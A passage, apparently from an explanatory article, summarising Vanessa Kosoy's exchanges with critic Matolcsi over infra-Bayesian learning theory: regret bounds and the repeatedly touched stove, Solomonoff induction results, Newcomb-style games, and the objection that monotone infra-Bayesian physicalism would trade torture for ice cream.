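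Matolcsi doubts that the problem can be fixed by adding hypotheses under which everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss. If the average is over a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations will refute every such hypothesis. If it is over the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to depend on the discount rate γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

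In the discussion that followed, Kosoy replied that the agent may touch the stove because it is exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances for no obvious reason. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already seen the stove burn its hand many times. Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound doesn't exclude the behaviour, but pointed out that a natural algorithm wouldn't touch the stove unless doing so was a good choice under some plausible hypothesis. She proposed a stricter standard, under which the agent's policy must also approach one that stays optimal when a little noise disturbs the environment. She soon withdrew it, because two hypotheses can both be true while no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may always have some reason to try the stove again.

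Matolcsi also describes a result that weakens the original case against classical priors. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that Solomonoff induction learns that every second bit is 0, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. The Bayesian agent described earlier, which failed at this task, had only two hypotheses. When Matolcsi wrote, it was an open question whether the result still holds if the regular bits are random, with a fixed chance of being 0. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, though, so the result doesn't help an agent with a limited set of hypotheses.

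Some of Matolcsi's complaints are out of date. In 2023 there were few proved results about infra-Bayesian learning, and Kosoy's regret bounds for bandits were still unpublished. Those bounds have since appeared, along with a small working agent and bounds for tasks with several steps. But his main doubt was whether a set of hypotheses small enough for an agent to store could describe the world in enough detail. Regret bounds don't address this because they assume that a suitable hypothesis is in the set. Kosoy expects a rich but tractable prior to exist, partly because deep learning succeeds in many fields with simple algorithms. No such prior is known for infra-Bayesian agents, and her later work with Pathak shows that even some simple robust bandits are NP-hard.

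### Impossible observations and negative values

Kosoy and her critics also discussed how far an agent should stick to its plan. One commenter objected that Nirvana contributes nothing to Newcomb's problem, because whoever sets up the problem adds it by hand. Kosoy answered that the theory can do without Nirvana and that learning matters more. In repeated games of this kind, classical reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best reward, while an infra-Bayesian learner reaches it if the hypotheses are pseudocausal.

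Kosoy doesn't think an agent should succeed in every such game. In the transparent version with a perfect predictor, the best policy may specify what the agent does after an observation that is impossible under its hypothesis. A learning agent that sees such an observation has to discard the hypothesis and act on the others. Kosoy accepts that the agent may then depart from its original plan, because otherwise it couldn't learn. Her defence of plans is therefore more limited than the resolute choice that Elga criticises.

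Matolcsi's most serious objection is to the values implied by the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which running more programs could never lower an agent's utility. Such an agent can't regard any experience as worse than nothing. It would create a world full of torture in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has some value and the value of the torture can't be negative.

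Kosoy recognised this as a serious problem. The best answer Matolcsi had heard from her was that the available universe is probably finite, so a region of torture takes up space that the agent could fill with something good. This didn't reassure him, because the agent could still force people to work in terrible conditions if that helped it reach more of the universe a little sooner. He called the framework a failure for this reason. He later argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same restriction under one fairly natural assumption.

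Kosoy's later version of physicalism, which drops the restriction, answers the objection as Matolcsi first raised it. It doesn't by itself answer his argument about ordinary infra-Bayesianism, which depends on whether one accepts the extra assumption.
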